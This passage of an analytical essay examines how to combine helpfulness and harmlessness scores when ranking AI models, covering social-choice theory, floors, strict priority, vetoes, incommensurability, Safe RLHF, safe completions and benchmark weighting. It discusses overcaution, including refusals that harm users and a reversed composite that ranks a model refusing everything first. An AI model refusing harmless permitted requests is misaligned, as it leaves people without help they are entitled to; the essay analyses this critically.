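Okasha's preferred solution comes from Amartya Sen, who replaced each voter's ranking with numerical scores. Arrow's problem returns unless these scores can be compared across criteria, but limited comparability is sometimes enough. If each criterion has a true zero and no negative values, people can compare percentage differences. For example, one theory might be 15% more accurate than another but have 10% less scope.

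When scores on different attributes are comparable, many methods satisfy Arrow's conditions, adapted to scores. Okasha points out that this leads back to Kuhn's problem of choosing among them. The same is true for AI models. Model A wins by the plain sum, B by the worst score, and C by a sum that gives harmlessness twice the weight of helpfulness, and all three methods satisfy the adapted conditions. So this solution requires someone to set an exchange rate between attributes, which voting was supposed to avoid.

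Okasha also warns that a comparison can serve no purpose even when it is "meaningful" in the technical sense that no permitted change of scale would reverse it. Two percentages are always comparable in this sense, but it doesn't follow that 70% helpfulness is as good as 70% harmlessness.

Stegenga objects in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2015) that science rarely has such scores. Nobody can say how much more fruitful one theory is than another, and even the standard measure of fit adds up squared errors only by convention, when it could use fourth powers instead. Okasha replies in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015) that the criteria don't need to share a scale, but agrees that the solution works only in some cases. AI evaluation has plenty of numerical scores, but Stegenga's point about conventions applies to reward models, whose units are a by-product of training.

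A less demanding option is to use grades. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes this for scientific theories, and Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, takes up a similar idea. For AI models, suppose that on both attributes a score of 80 or more is good, 60 to 79 is fair and anything lower is poor. A is then good on helpfulness and fair on harmlessness, so it beats B, which is fair on both, and C, which is poor on helpfulness and good on harmlessness. But if helpfulness only has to reach 50 to be fair, while harmlessness has to reach 70 to be fair and 90 to be good, C wins with fair on helpfulness and good on harmlessness. The people who set the boundaries therefore decide which levels of help and harm are equivalent.

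### Relying on patterns in the rankings

Another option is to drop the requirement that a procedure handle every combination of orders. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that this requirement is inappropriate for choosing theories, although related theorems still limit the options when enough combinations remain possible. As Okasha explains the argument, some combinations can never occur because some criteria are rigid. New data can change which theory is more accurate but not which is simpler.

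A few attributes of AI models are rigid in this sense, such as the number of parameters, but helpfulness and harmlessness are not, because nobody knows how models rank on them until the tests are complete. A leaderboard also has to rank models that don't exist yet, which makes it hard to rule out combinations in advance.

Gordienko and colleagues instead check whether the actual results have a helpful pattern. The best-known pattern is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if you can arrange the models along a line so that, for every metric, models on each side of the top-ranked model rank lower the farther they are from it. In 1948, Duncan Black showed that majority voting then produces no cycles, as long as the number of metrics is odd. Majority voting also meets Arrow's other conditions in this case.

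On MMLU, the rankings for each subject were single-peaked in all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 settings, each of which combined a group of models with a set of three to six metrics. That is 41%, but several details make it less encouraging:

- Three metrics that rank three models at random are single-peaked 78% of the time, and many of the groups had only three models.
- Only 975 of the 1,426 settings had an odd number of metrics, which Black's result requires.
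- The share was 99% when all the metrics were versions of accuracy, which differ only in how strictly they match the text of an answer. It was 33% when at least one metric measured time or length.

Two other patterns prevent cycles. In one, the metrics agree on how to split the models into groups, and in the other, the metrics are nearly unanimous. In 46% of settings, at least one of the three patterns held in all subjects.

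Majority voting over two versions of accuracy and one efficiency metric almost never produced a cycle, but the two accuracy votes usually outweigh the third. With one version of accuracy and both time and length, 81% of the rankings were free of cycles. The choice of metrics, and how many of them represent each attribute, therefore affects both whether a ranking is consistent and which attribute controls it. Stegenga raises this problem for theories under the heading "Voter fraud." Nobody has a principled list of criteria comparable to an election's list of voters, or a rule for how finely to split the criteria.

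A ranking can be consistent and still trade one attribute for another at an odd rate. On questions about human aging, a different model ranked first on each of accuracy, time and length, but the rankings were single-peaked, so majority voting gave a consistent ranking. It put one version of GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and another version of GPT-4 last. GPT-3.5 beat the last-placed version despite being 9.4 percentage points less accurate, because it was 0.09 seconds faster and its answers were about a hundredth of a byte shorter.

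The rankings of A, B and C are already single-peaked along the line A, B, C, but with two attributes every vote is tied. Adding speed as a third attribute breaks the ties. Since helpfulness and harmlessness cancel out on every pair, the overall order is the order on speed. This order is complete and free of cycles, but it doesn't reflect how the models compare on helpfulness and harmlessness, the two attributes it was meant to balance.

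### Stopping short of a complete ranking

A buyer may need only the best model, not a complete ranking. Okasha notes that asking only for the best option in each set doesn't help much, because similar impossibility theorems apply if the choices from different sets have to be reasonably consistent with one another.

When the patterns don't hold, Gordienko and colleagues first check whether majority voting gives a complete ranking anyway. If not, they look for a model that beats every other model. If there isn't one, they take the smallest group of models in which every member beats every model outside it. They tested this on 80 datasets from OpenML, ranking seven prediction methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time. Majority voting gave a complete ranking on 40 datasets and an overall winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the group left out at least one of the seven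 methods.

They suggest choosing from the group according to the application's priorities, for example by taking the most accurate model if accuracy is the main objective. Accuracy then determines the choice among the models where the metrics conflict.

With two attributes, this procedure can be less useful than dominance. For models A to E, it returns the Pareto front (A, B and C), and someone still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for harmlessness. Adding model F makes the procedure return all six models, because F ties with C, D ties with F and E ties with D, so no smaller group beats everything outside it. Dominance would still exclude D, E and F.

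## Should harm avoidance be traded against helpfulness at all?

Most of the metrics described so far let enough extra helpfulness make up for a loss of harmlessness. Many people think this is wrong for at least some harms. For example, excellent coding help doesn't seem to offset a working recipe for nerve gas. Floors, strict priority and vetoes each limit this tradeoff in a different way.

### Floors and strict priority

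A floor is a minimum harmlessness score, *t*. The rule is to

maximize *h* subject to *s* ≥ *t*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is harmlessness. Models A, B and C score (90, 60), (68, 72) and (50, 90), so each of them can win:

| Floor | Models that pass | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | A, B, C | A |
| 70 | B, C | B |
| 85 | C | C |

B wins if the floor is above 60 but no higher than 72, although no weighted sum ranks it first. If the floor is above 90, no model passes and the rule returns nothing.

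No amount of helpfulness can make up for falling even one point short of the harmlessness floor, and harmlessness above the floor doesn't improve a model's ranking. With a floor of 70, B beats a model at (67, 100) because B is one point more helpful, even though the other model never gives a harmful answer.

Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, compares harmlessness first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. It ranks C first. It would also rank a model that scores 1 on helpfulness and 90.1 on harmlessness above one that scores 90 on both, giving up 89 points of helpfulness to prevent one harmful answer per thousand. Few people would accept that exchange, and the 0.1-point difference might be due to chance, since a harmlessness score of 90 on a test of 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about one point.

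The obvious repair, treating harmlessness scores within, say, 2 points of each other as tied, can produce cycles. For example, three models could score (90, 87), (70, 88.5) and (50, 90) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The first beats the second and the second beats the third, because each pair counts as tied on harmlessness and the more helpful model wins. But the third beats the first, because their harmlessness scores are 3 points apart. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this kind of rule in 1969 and found people whose choices formed such cycles.

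*gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) describes a rule that combines a floor with strict priority. Thresholded lexicographic ordering compares models first on min(*s*, *t*), their harmlessness capped at a threshold, and then breaks ties on helpfulness, *h*. With a threshold of 70, A counts as 60 while B and C both count as 70, and B wins on helpfulness. With a threshold of 95, which no model reaches, C wins because it is the safest. A threshold of 100 gives harmlessness strict priority, and with a threshold of 0, harmlessness doesn't count.

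Training a model with this rule is harder than training it with a weighted sum, because standard learning algorithms assume that rewards add up from step to step, and capped rewards don't. According to Dornheim, the rule works only for tasks that end, and only if the attributes with thresholds are scored at the end. The rule is therefore better suited to a chatbot whose finished answer gets one safety score than to an agent that could do damage at any step.

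### Vetoes

The French operations researcher Bernard Roy began publishing the ELECTRE methods in 1968. They ask, for each pair of models, whether there is a strong enough case that one is at least as good as the other. In a simple version, model X outranks model Y if both of these hold:

- The attributes on which X is at least as good as Y carry at least a set share of the total weight.
- Y doesn't lead X on any attribute by more than that attribute's veto threshold.

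Suppose helpfulness has 60% of the weight, the required share is 60%, and the veto threshold for harmlessness is 20 points. A outranks B because it is more helpful and only 12 points behind on harmlessness. B likewise outranks C, although it is 18 points less harmless. But A is 30 points behind C on harmlessness, so the veto prevents A from outranking C. C doesn't outrank A either, because harmlessness has only 40% of the weight. A and C are therefore incomparable.

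The method then returns a shortlist in which no model outranks another, and each excluded model is outranked by at least one model on the list. Here the shortlist is A and C. A veto threshold of 10 would shortlist all three models, and a threshold of 40 would leave only A.

A veto depends on the gap between two models' scores, so two very harmful models can pass each other's vetoes. Withdrawing one model can also change whether another makes the shortlist. If A were withdrawn, C would lose its place and B would be the only model on the shortlist. A floor depends only on each model's own score, so withdrawing A would not affect whether C passes.

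### Values without a common measure

ELECTRE leaves some pairs unranked because the case for either side is too weak. Some philosophers go further and argue that certain pairs have no correct ranking. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. The standard way to argue that such pairs exist is the small-improvement argument. For A and C, it goes as follows:

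1. A careful and well-informed person judges that A is not better than C and that C is not better than A.
2. A slightly improved version of A, at (91, 60), is better than A.
3. If A and C were equally good, the improved version would also be better than C.
4. But one more point of helpfulness doesn't settle the matter, and the improved version is not better than C.
5. So A and C are not equally good either.

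Ruth Chang accepts this conclusion but argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options are still comparable, because they can stand in a fourth relation, "on a par." In our example, the argument starts with a model at (50, 60), which is clearly comparable with C because C dominates it. Raising that model's helpfulness one point at a time eventually turns it into A. If one small improvement on a single attribute can never make a comparable pair incomparable, then A and C are comparable too. That premise is open to doubt because it resembles the one behind the paradox of the heap, that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else.

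John Broome replies in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) that "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is. On this view, step 1 is wrong because the claim that A is better than C is indeterminate, not false. One point of helpfulness doesn't settle whether A is better, just as growing one hair doesn't settle whether a borderline case is bald.

Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for Raz's kind of incommensurability. The argument relies on the principle that if it is false that C is better than A, but not false that A is better than C, then A is better. Suppose there were a zone in which both claims were plainly false. If its edges were vague, the principle would apply there and make one option better, so the edges would have to be sharp, which Broome finds implausible. Critics have mostly attacked the principle.

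All three views can lead to the same practical method of using a range of exchange rates instead of one. Suppose every rate from 1.1 to 1.6 points of helpfulness per point of harmlessness is reasonable. A and C both beat B at every rate in this range, so the method ranks them above B. But A beats C below 1.33 and loses above it, so the method leaves A and C unranked against each other. Dominance ranks none of the three.

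The views have different implications for a metric that always returns a winner. If Raz is right, any ranking of an incommensurable pair is false. If Chang is right, the ranking is also false, and so is calling the pair tied. If Broome is right, the metric draws a sharp line through a vague area, like a law that makes people adults at 18. Such a line can be useful as long as people understand that it was chosen rather than discovered.

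Complete rankings do have a practical advantage. A company that treats unranked models as interchangeable might replace the improved version of A with C, and later replace C with A. Neither swap looks like a mistake, but the company ends up with a worse model than it started with. A single composite score prevents this, as does keeping a record of past models and never choosing one that an earlier model dominates.

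### The case for trading

Refusals can hurt people too. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, or how much of a painkiller is too much, may come to harm if the model won't answer. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) committed to giving ChatGPT's users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. A harmlessness score that counts every refusal as safe leaves out the harms that refusals cause, so giving that score strict priority prioritizes preventing only the harms that the test measures, rather than harm in general.

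Nor can any useful model reduce the risk to zero. Take the curved front from earlier sections, where harmlessness equals 100 − *h*²/100:

| Floor | Helpfulness at the floor | Helpfulness cost of one more point of harmlessness, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 40 | 1.25 |
| 99 | 10 | 5 |
| 99.96 | 2 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | no limit |

The last column is an exchange rate, 50 ÷ *h*. A developer who sets the floor at 99 instead of 84 is willing to lose up to 5 points of helpfulness for one more point of harmlessness, and someone with a constant exchange rate of 5 would have chosen the same model. With a floor, the developer still makes the value judgment by choosing the threshold.

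But a floor and a fixed exchange rate respond differently when technology improves. Suppose better training changes the front to 100 − *h*²/200, so that each level of helpfulness causes half as much harm. With a floor of 84, helpfulness rises from 40 to about 57 and harmlessness stays the same. With a constant exchange rate of 1.25, helpfulness rises to 80 and harmlessness falls from 84 to 68. Each unit of harm now comes with more help, so a developer who follows the fixed rate accepts more harm. Anyone who thinks progress should never make a product more dangerous has a reason to prefer the floor.

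### When an average hides the worst answers

Opponents of trading harm avoidance against helpfulness can also object to the harmlessness score itself. Suppose two models answer 10,000 prompts. Their harmful answers are insults, which do mild harm, and one usable weapon recipe, which does grave harm.

| Model | Mildly harmful answers | Grave answers | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 | 99.00 |
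| Q | 20 | 1 | 99.79 |

Q has the better average. The highest multiplier in the ROK-FORTRESS benchmark counts a grave answer three times as much as a mild one, and Q would still lead with that multiplier, because the harm totals would be 100 for P and 23 for Q. P does better only if the recipe is worse than 80 insults, and most people would probably say it is.

A floor on the average doesn't help. Both models pass a floor of 99, and a floor of 99.5 would reject P and keep Q. To exclude Q, the floor has to apply to grave answers as a separate attribute.

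Even then, the test may miss grave answers. If a model gives a grave answer to one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of finding none. Testers would need about 30,000 prompts with no grave answers to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, 10 million similar requests would produce about 1,000 grave answers.

Defenders of trading can reply that the weight was too small. If one grave answer counted as much as 10,000 insults, P would easily outscore Q, and a weighted sum allows such a weight. But Q's score would then be about 99.8 if the test missed the recipe and below zero if it didn't. Such a score would mostly show whether that one answer appeared, which a separate count would show more clearly.

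### Limits in training

Developers have tried to build limits of this kind into training. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues trained separate models to score an answer's helpfulness and its harm, or cost. As Li and colleagues summarize the goal, leaving aside a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, it is to

maximize average reward subject to cost ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer

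Nobody can check every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. Training maximizes reward − λ × cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Each step therefore maximizes a weighted sum, and training enforces the limit by adjusting the weight.

The results that Li and colleagues report for this method show how much an average can conceal. They tested versions of Mistral-7B, with harmlessness again as the negative of cost:

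| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |

The Safe RLHF version has a positive average harmlessness score, so by these scores its average cost is below zero, yet nearly a third of its answers are harmful. The original model's average harmlessness was already positive, which may be why training raised helpfulness but barely changed harmlessness. Li and colleagues write that Safe RLHF often makes models harmless but unhelpful, though their own test results show no sign of this.

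In 2025, OpenAI moved from a strict rule about requests to a graded judgment of answers. Under the older comply-or-refuse training, a model's response depended on what the user seemed to intend. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting fireworks but refused when the user asked for the same information in more suspicious words. The newer method, safe completion, rewards each answer with the product mentioned earlier, helpfulness times safety (*h* × *s*), where both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe or definite violation of OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline violation gets a score between 0 and 1.

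The product acts as a constraint only when *s* is 0, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as maximizing helpfulness within safety constraints. A complete answer with a borderline safety score of 0.6 gets a reward of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, while a fully safe but vaguer answer with a helpfulness of 0.5 gets only 0.5. The reward also can't fall below 0, so a dangerous recipe scores the same as a safe but useless answer. If a complete answer has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being a severe violation, its expected reward is therefore 0.8, which is still higher than the vaguer answer's 0.5. If severe violations scored −10, the expected reward would be −1.2.

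The measured results are nevertheless good. Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with safe completions, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking answered safely more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, which could serve good or bad purposes, and by 10 points on malicious ones. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, its unsafe answers were also less harmful, with 14.7% posing a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On prompts about illicit behavior, human reviewers found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%.

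The two models differ in much more than their safety training. In the first section's cleaner comparison, where the models differed only in safety training, the reviewers also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers as clearly unsafe. That model did slightly worse on malicious requests, but Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. The results are evidence against the view that only a firm refusal is safe. But 620 prompts are far too few to measure a failure rate of one in 10,000, so the results can't settle the question for the rarest and gravest harms.

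### Firm boundaries with judgment inside them

OpenAI's current Model Spec, published on October 29, 2026, combines limits with trade-offs. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the aim is for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, within human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes harm minimization, one of the five values, as both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) says most of the other rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

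In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the red lines unchanged from the old version and the chain of command fundamentally the same. The red lines rule out any help with weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse or mass surveillance, among other things. The chain of command is a form of strict priority, applied to instructions instead of scores. In the 2025 version, OpenAI ranked instructions in five levels, from root rules, which nobody can override, to guidelines, which a model can set aside if the context suggests it. A higher-level instruction overrides a lower one, however much following the lower one would have helped. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. This treats inaction as the safer mistake, which is often true for requests about weapons but less often in medical emergencies.

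Within the boundaries, someone still has to weigh one value against another. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written before the October revision, concedes that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. For gray areas, OpenAI gives its models lists of considerations. For example, an agent should weigh avoiding irreversible actions against finishing the task quickly. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

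The boundaries can also change. The October revision removed the rule about controlling side effects from the root level and let users explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may make little difference in practice. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### Can one number represent such a structure?

A single number can represent a floor:

score = *h* if *s* ≥ *t*, and *s* − *t* if *s* < *t*

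With a floor of 70, B scores 68, C scores 50 and A scores −10. The score jumps at the floor, from −0.1 for a model at (90, 69.9) to 90 for one at (90, 70), so measurement error matters most for models close to the floor.

If scores can take any value, no formula can combine them into a single number that gives harmlessness strict priority over helpfulness, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954. Each level of harmlessness would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the different levels of helpfulness. Every stretch contains at least one fraction, but there are more possible levels of harmlessness than there are fractions. Rounding the scores removes the problem. If harmlessness (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*) have one decimal place, 1,001 × *s* + *h* gives the right order, because the smallest possible gain in harmlessness adds 100.1 and helpfulness can add at most 100.

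No single number can represent vetoes or incommensurable values, because it would always rank A and C or tie them. A pair of numbers for each option comes closer. At an exchange rate of 1.1, the weighted sums are 156 for A, 147 for B and 149 for C. At 1.6, they are 186, 183 and 194. Together, the sums show that B is last at both rates and that the order of A and C depends on the rate.

The Model Spec's boundaries apply to each answer, so no formula that starts from average scores can represent them. An evaluation would have to count violations separately and use a composite score only for the trade-offs that the boundaries allow.

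Hypervolume has a closer connection to floors than its definition suggests. Measured from (0, 0), it adds up the best helpfulness available under every possible floor from 0 to 100. For A, B and C, that is 90 for floors up to 60, then 68 up to 72, then 50 up to 90, and nothing above that:

60 × 90 + 12 × 68 + 18 × 50 = 7,116

Raising the reference point's harmlessness coordinate to 50 leaves out floors below 50. This suits someone who is sure the right floor is at least 50 but has no idea how much higher it should be. For someone who has already settled on a floor of 70, even raising the coordinate to 70 doesn't work. Measured from (0, 70), C has a hypervolume of 1,000 and B has 136, although B is the most helpful model that meets the floor.

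## How much do these choices change in practice?

The made-up models A, B and C change places easily because every gain in helpfulness among them comes with a loss of harmlessness. Real models don't always have this tradeoff, and if one beats another on every attribute, no set of positive weights can reverse their order. Weights therefore have little effect on a ranking unless the attributes conflict.

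With two attributes and no ties, the share of pairs whose order the weights can reverse depends on Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between the two attributes' rankings. Kendall's τ is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

share of pairs in which each model leads on one attribute = (1 − τ) ÷ 2

For A, B and C, τ is −1, so changing the weights can reverse the order of all three pairs. If τ were 0.9, changing them could reverse only 5% of pairs. This share is an upper limit, because a small change in the weights reverses only pairs whose totals were already close.

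### Safety tests that conflict

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Five reward refusing harmful requests. A sixth, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The other two test truthfulness and harm that depends on context.

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the version used here, a model with ability θ passes a question with probability

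1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability scores. They then looked for a few underlying factors that could explain how 134 of the models differed on those scores.

There is strong evidence that safety is more than one quality. One factor explained 47% of the variance, when it should have explained most of it if safety were a single quality. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors are, in order, how strictly a model refuses, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some statistical criteria favored two factors over three.

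The sharpest conflict is within the first factor. Ability scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the tests that reward refusing harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but between −0.77 and −0.67 with OR-Bench-Hard. If the scores follow a joint bell curve, τ equals (2 ÷ π) × arcsin(correlation). The choice of weights could then reverse the order of about 15% of model pairs when someone combines HarmBench with SORRY-Bench, and between 73% and 78% when someone combines either with OR-Bench-Hard.

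How much the attributes conflict also depends on the prompts and models. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models. OR-Bench-Hard uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and strict and lenient models may differ most on these requests.

### Making a composite coherent

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also examined which benchmarks make sense to average by calculating the mean signed correlation between the benchmarks in each composite. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the mean is (0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67) ÷ 3 = −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score changes the sign of its two correlations, which raises the mean to 0.78.

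The reversed version of OR-Bench-Hard is also easier to estimate from a short test. With 25 questions chosen to suit each model, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, up from 0.79 before the reversal. The reversal also made the average of all eight benchmarks easier to estimate, raising the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 random questions.

But the reversal changes what counts as good behavior. OR-Bench-Hard originally gives a model credit for answering harmless requests, while the reversed score gives it credit for refusing them. Three made-up models show the effect:

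| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Plain average | Average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Usually tells harmful from harmless | 80 | 80 | 90 | 83.3 | 56.7 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 0 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues interpret the reversed average for these three benchmarks as a measure of strictness, and it is a good one. If it were used to rank models from best to worst, a model that refuses everything would come first. The paper describes reversing the score in the eight-benchmark average as "correcting the composite." This makes the average more consistent, but it doesn't make it a better guide to which model to use.

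The plain average also involves a value judgment. With all eight benchmarks, gaining one point on each of the five harm-refusal tests offsets losing five points on OR-Bench-Hard. The number of available benchmarks sets this exchange rate, just as the number of tests does when an attribute is split into several.

### Rankings that barely moved

Three other benchmarks publish composite scores and test how much the ranking depends on the weights. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) has models run a simulated online clothing store. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores how models use data tools to answer financial questions. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has models take part in psychology experiments through a web browser.

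| Benchmark | Published weights | Alternatives | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoreBench | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1; first attribute only | One pair among seven models swapped under the first alternative |
| FinTrace | Nine equal weights | Dropping each measure in turn; equal weights for groups of measures; the median | At most one pair among 13 models swapped |
| CogArena | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60; 0.20, 0.40, 0.40; last attribute only | None among four models, counting all sessions |

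These results show that the published rankings don't depend on the exact weights. Weights may still matter in other cases, because the result of such a check depends on how much the attributes conflict and how far the weights move.

In StoreBench, the attributes hardly conflict. The weights apply to business (how much the store's net assets grow), reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and continuity (attending to the store throughout the task). All seven models have a perfect continuity score. Of the 21 pairs of models, 20 have the same order on business and reliability, so no positive weights could reverse them. The exception is the pair that swapped:

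| | Business | Reliability | Composite at 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Composite at 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 |

The check covered only the models, but the benchmark also compares them with human experts. The humans scored 0.708 and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.700. DeepSeek scored slightly higher on business (0.614 against 0.599), and the humans scored higher on reliability (0.944 against 0.852). The humans lead only if a point of reliability is worth more than about 0.16 points of business. It is worth 0.29 under the published weights, but DeepSeek leads if only business counts, which was one of the tested alternatives.

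The human average also depends on which attempts are counted. The human results include three cases where a later attempt replaced a completed one, twice after coaching and once after a platform fault. Counting the earliest completed attempts instead lowers the human average to 0.656, behind both DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.668).

### Conflicts that mild reweighting misses

FinTrace's measures conflict more than its stable ranking suggests. The nine measures include choosing the right tools, avoiding unnecessary steps and giving a correct final answer. In the published scores, one model matches or beats the other on all nine in only 25 of the 78 pairs of models. Much of the conflict involves the two efficiency measures, and without them that count rises to 56 pairs.

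Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, has perfect scores on both efficiency measures and the lowest scores on the other seven. Cao and colleagues explain that the weakest models look efficient because they call few tools, or the wrong ones.

The ranking stayed stable partly because the alternatives were mild. No weighted average gave any measure more than about 17% of the total weight. Larger changes in weight affect the middle of this ranking much more than the top. Suppose someone who pays for every tool call gives efficiency half the weight and splits the rest equally among the benchmark's other three groups of measures: choosing the right tools, sound process and good answers. OSS-120B, an open-weight model, then rises from 11th place to 7th, and Gemini-3-Flash falls from 8th to 12th. Claude Opus 4.6 stays first, and Qwen-3.5-9B would overtake it only if efficiency had about 93% of the weight.

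Cao and colleagues also repeated the scoring with a different AI judge. This swapped two pairs of models in the ranking, more than any of their changes to the weights did.

CogArena's composite score gives weight to finishing the experiment, performing accurately and behaving in ways that people reliably do, such as cooperating with someone who has just cooperated. The benchmark also includes a script that presses random valid keys. The script always finishes, so it has a perfect completion score, which none of the four models achieved. Its composite score is 31.3, higher than the 26.4 of the lowest-ranked model, Qwen3-VL-235B.

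When only human-like patterns count, the Qwen model scores higher than the script, at about 22.8 to 18.4. The script still scores higher under the other two alternative weightings. Whether this model does better than pressing keys at random therefore depends on the weights, although the order of the four models stays the same.

A rule about missing data had an even larger effect. Many sessions ended too early to test for most of the human-like patterns. Fernandez and colleagues count these sessions in the main ranking but also report averages without them. Excluding them raises the Qwen model's average from 26.4 to 48.3 and moves it from fourth place to third, because only 41 of its 100 sessions had enough data. If human-like patterns then get all the weight, it rises to second.

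The first average suits a user who needs the model to finish the job, and the second suits a psychologist who wants to know how the model behaves when it finishes. Choosing between them involves a value judgment, like choosing a weight.

### When the metric becomes the training target

So far the models have stayed the same while the scoring changed. But when a developer trains on a composite score, the score's exchange rate between attributes changes the model too. Training adjusts the model to raise the score, so the model becomes less helpful and more harmless whenever the gain in harmlessness adds more to the score than the loss of helpfulness takes away.

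On the curved front from earlier sections, harmlessness equals 100 − *h*²/100, where *h* is helpfulness. If a point of harmlessness is worth *k* points of helpfulness, the best model on the front has a helpfulness of 50 ÷ *k*, as long as *k* is at least 0.5.

| Exchange rate, *k* | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmful answers per 100 test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 93.75 | 6.25 |
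| 4 | 12.5 | 98.44 | 1.56 |

A reader who disagrees with a leaderboard's exchange rate can recalculate the ranking from the separate scores, but a user of a trained model can't. The exchange rate has already shaped how the model tends to respond, including to prompts nobody tested.

### Training to maximize hypervolume

Developers can also use hypervolume as the training target. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, introduced a method called HaM for cases where users' preferences are unknown. It trains several versions of a language model together so that they offer different trade-offs. The versions share most of the network, but each has its own final layer. Training works as follows:

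1. For each version and attribute, multiply the reward of every example response by the logarithm of the probability that the version gives to that response. Average the results to get a score *L*, which is never above zero.
2. Rescale the score to max((*L* + *z*) ÷ *z*, 0), where *z* is a positive number that the developer chooses.
3. Calculate the hypervolume of all the versions' rescaled scores from (0, 0), and adjust the versions to increase it.

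Rewards run from 0 to 1, so a version raises its score on an attribute mainly by making highly rewarded responses more likely.

The parameter *z*, which Mukherjee and colleagues introduce as a tunable way to clip very low scores, also sets the reference point, because a rescaled score is zero when *L* = −*z*. For a single version with scores *L*ₕ for helpfulness and *L*ₛ for harmlessness, the exchange rate is (*L*ₕ + *z*) ÷ (*L*ₛ + *z*) points of helpfulness per point of harmlessness. If the scores are −1 and −2, the rate is 3 when *z* is 2.5 but only about 1.06 when *z* is 20. If *z* is 1.5, the rescaled harmlessness score is clipped to zero, which makes the hypervolume zero. Small improvements on either attribute then leave the hypervolume at zero, so it gives training no direction to follow.

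When there are several versions, a large *z* favors specialists. In the running example, moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (−1000, −1000) raises the value of one more point of helpfulness for model A from 60 to 1,060, while the value for model B, in the middle, stays at 12. Training would therefore focus on making the most helpful version more helpful and the most harmless version more harmless.

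Maximizing hypervolume also amounts to using weights that change during training, because each version's exchange rate depends on the other versions' scores. The rates calculated earlier for A, B and C, with (0, 0) as the reference point, correspond to weights on harmlessness of 27%, 60% and 74%.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested HaM with five versions each of OPT-350M and OPT-6.7B, two older open models. They compared it with SCA, which trains a separate model for each of several fixed weightings, and RiC, which states the desired trade-off in the prompt. They judged the methods by whether one method's whole front dominated another's.

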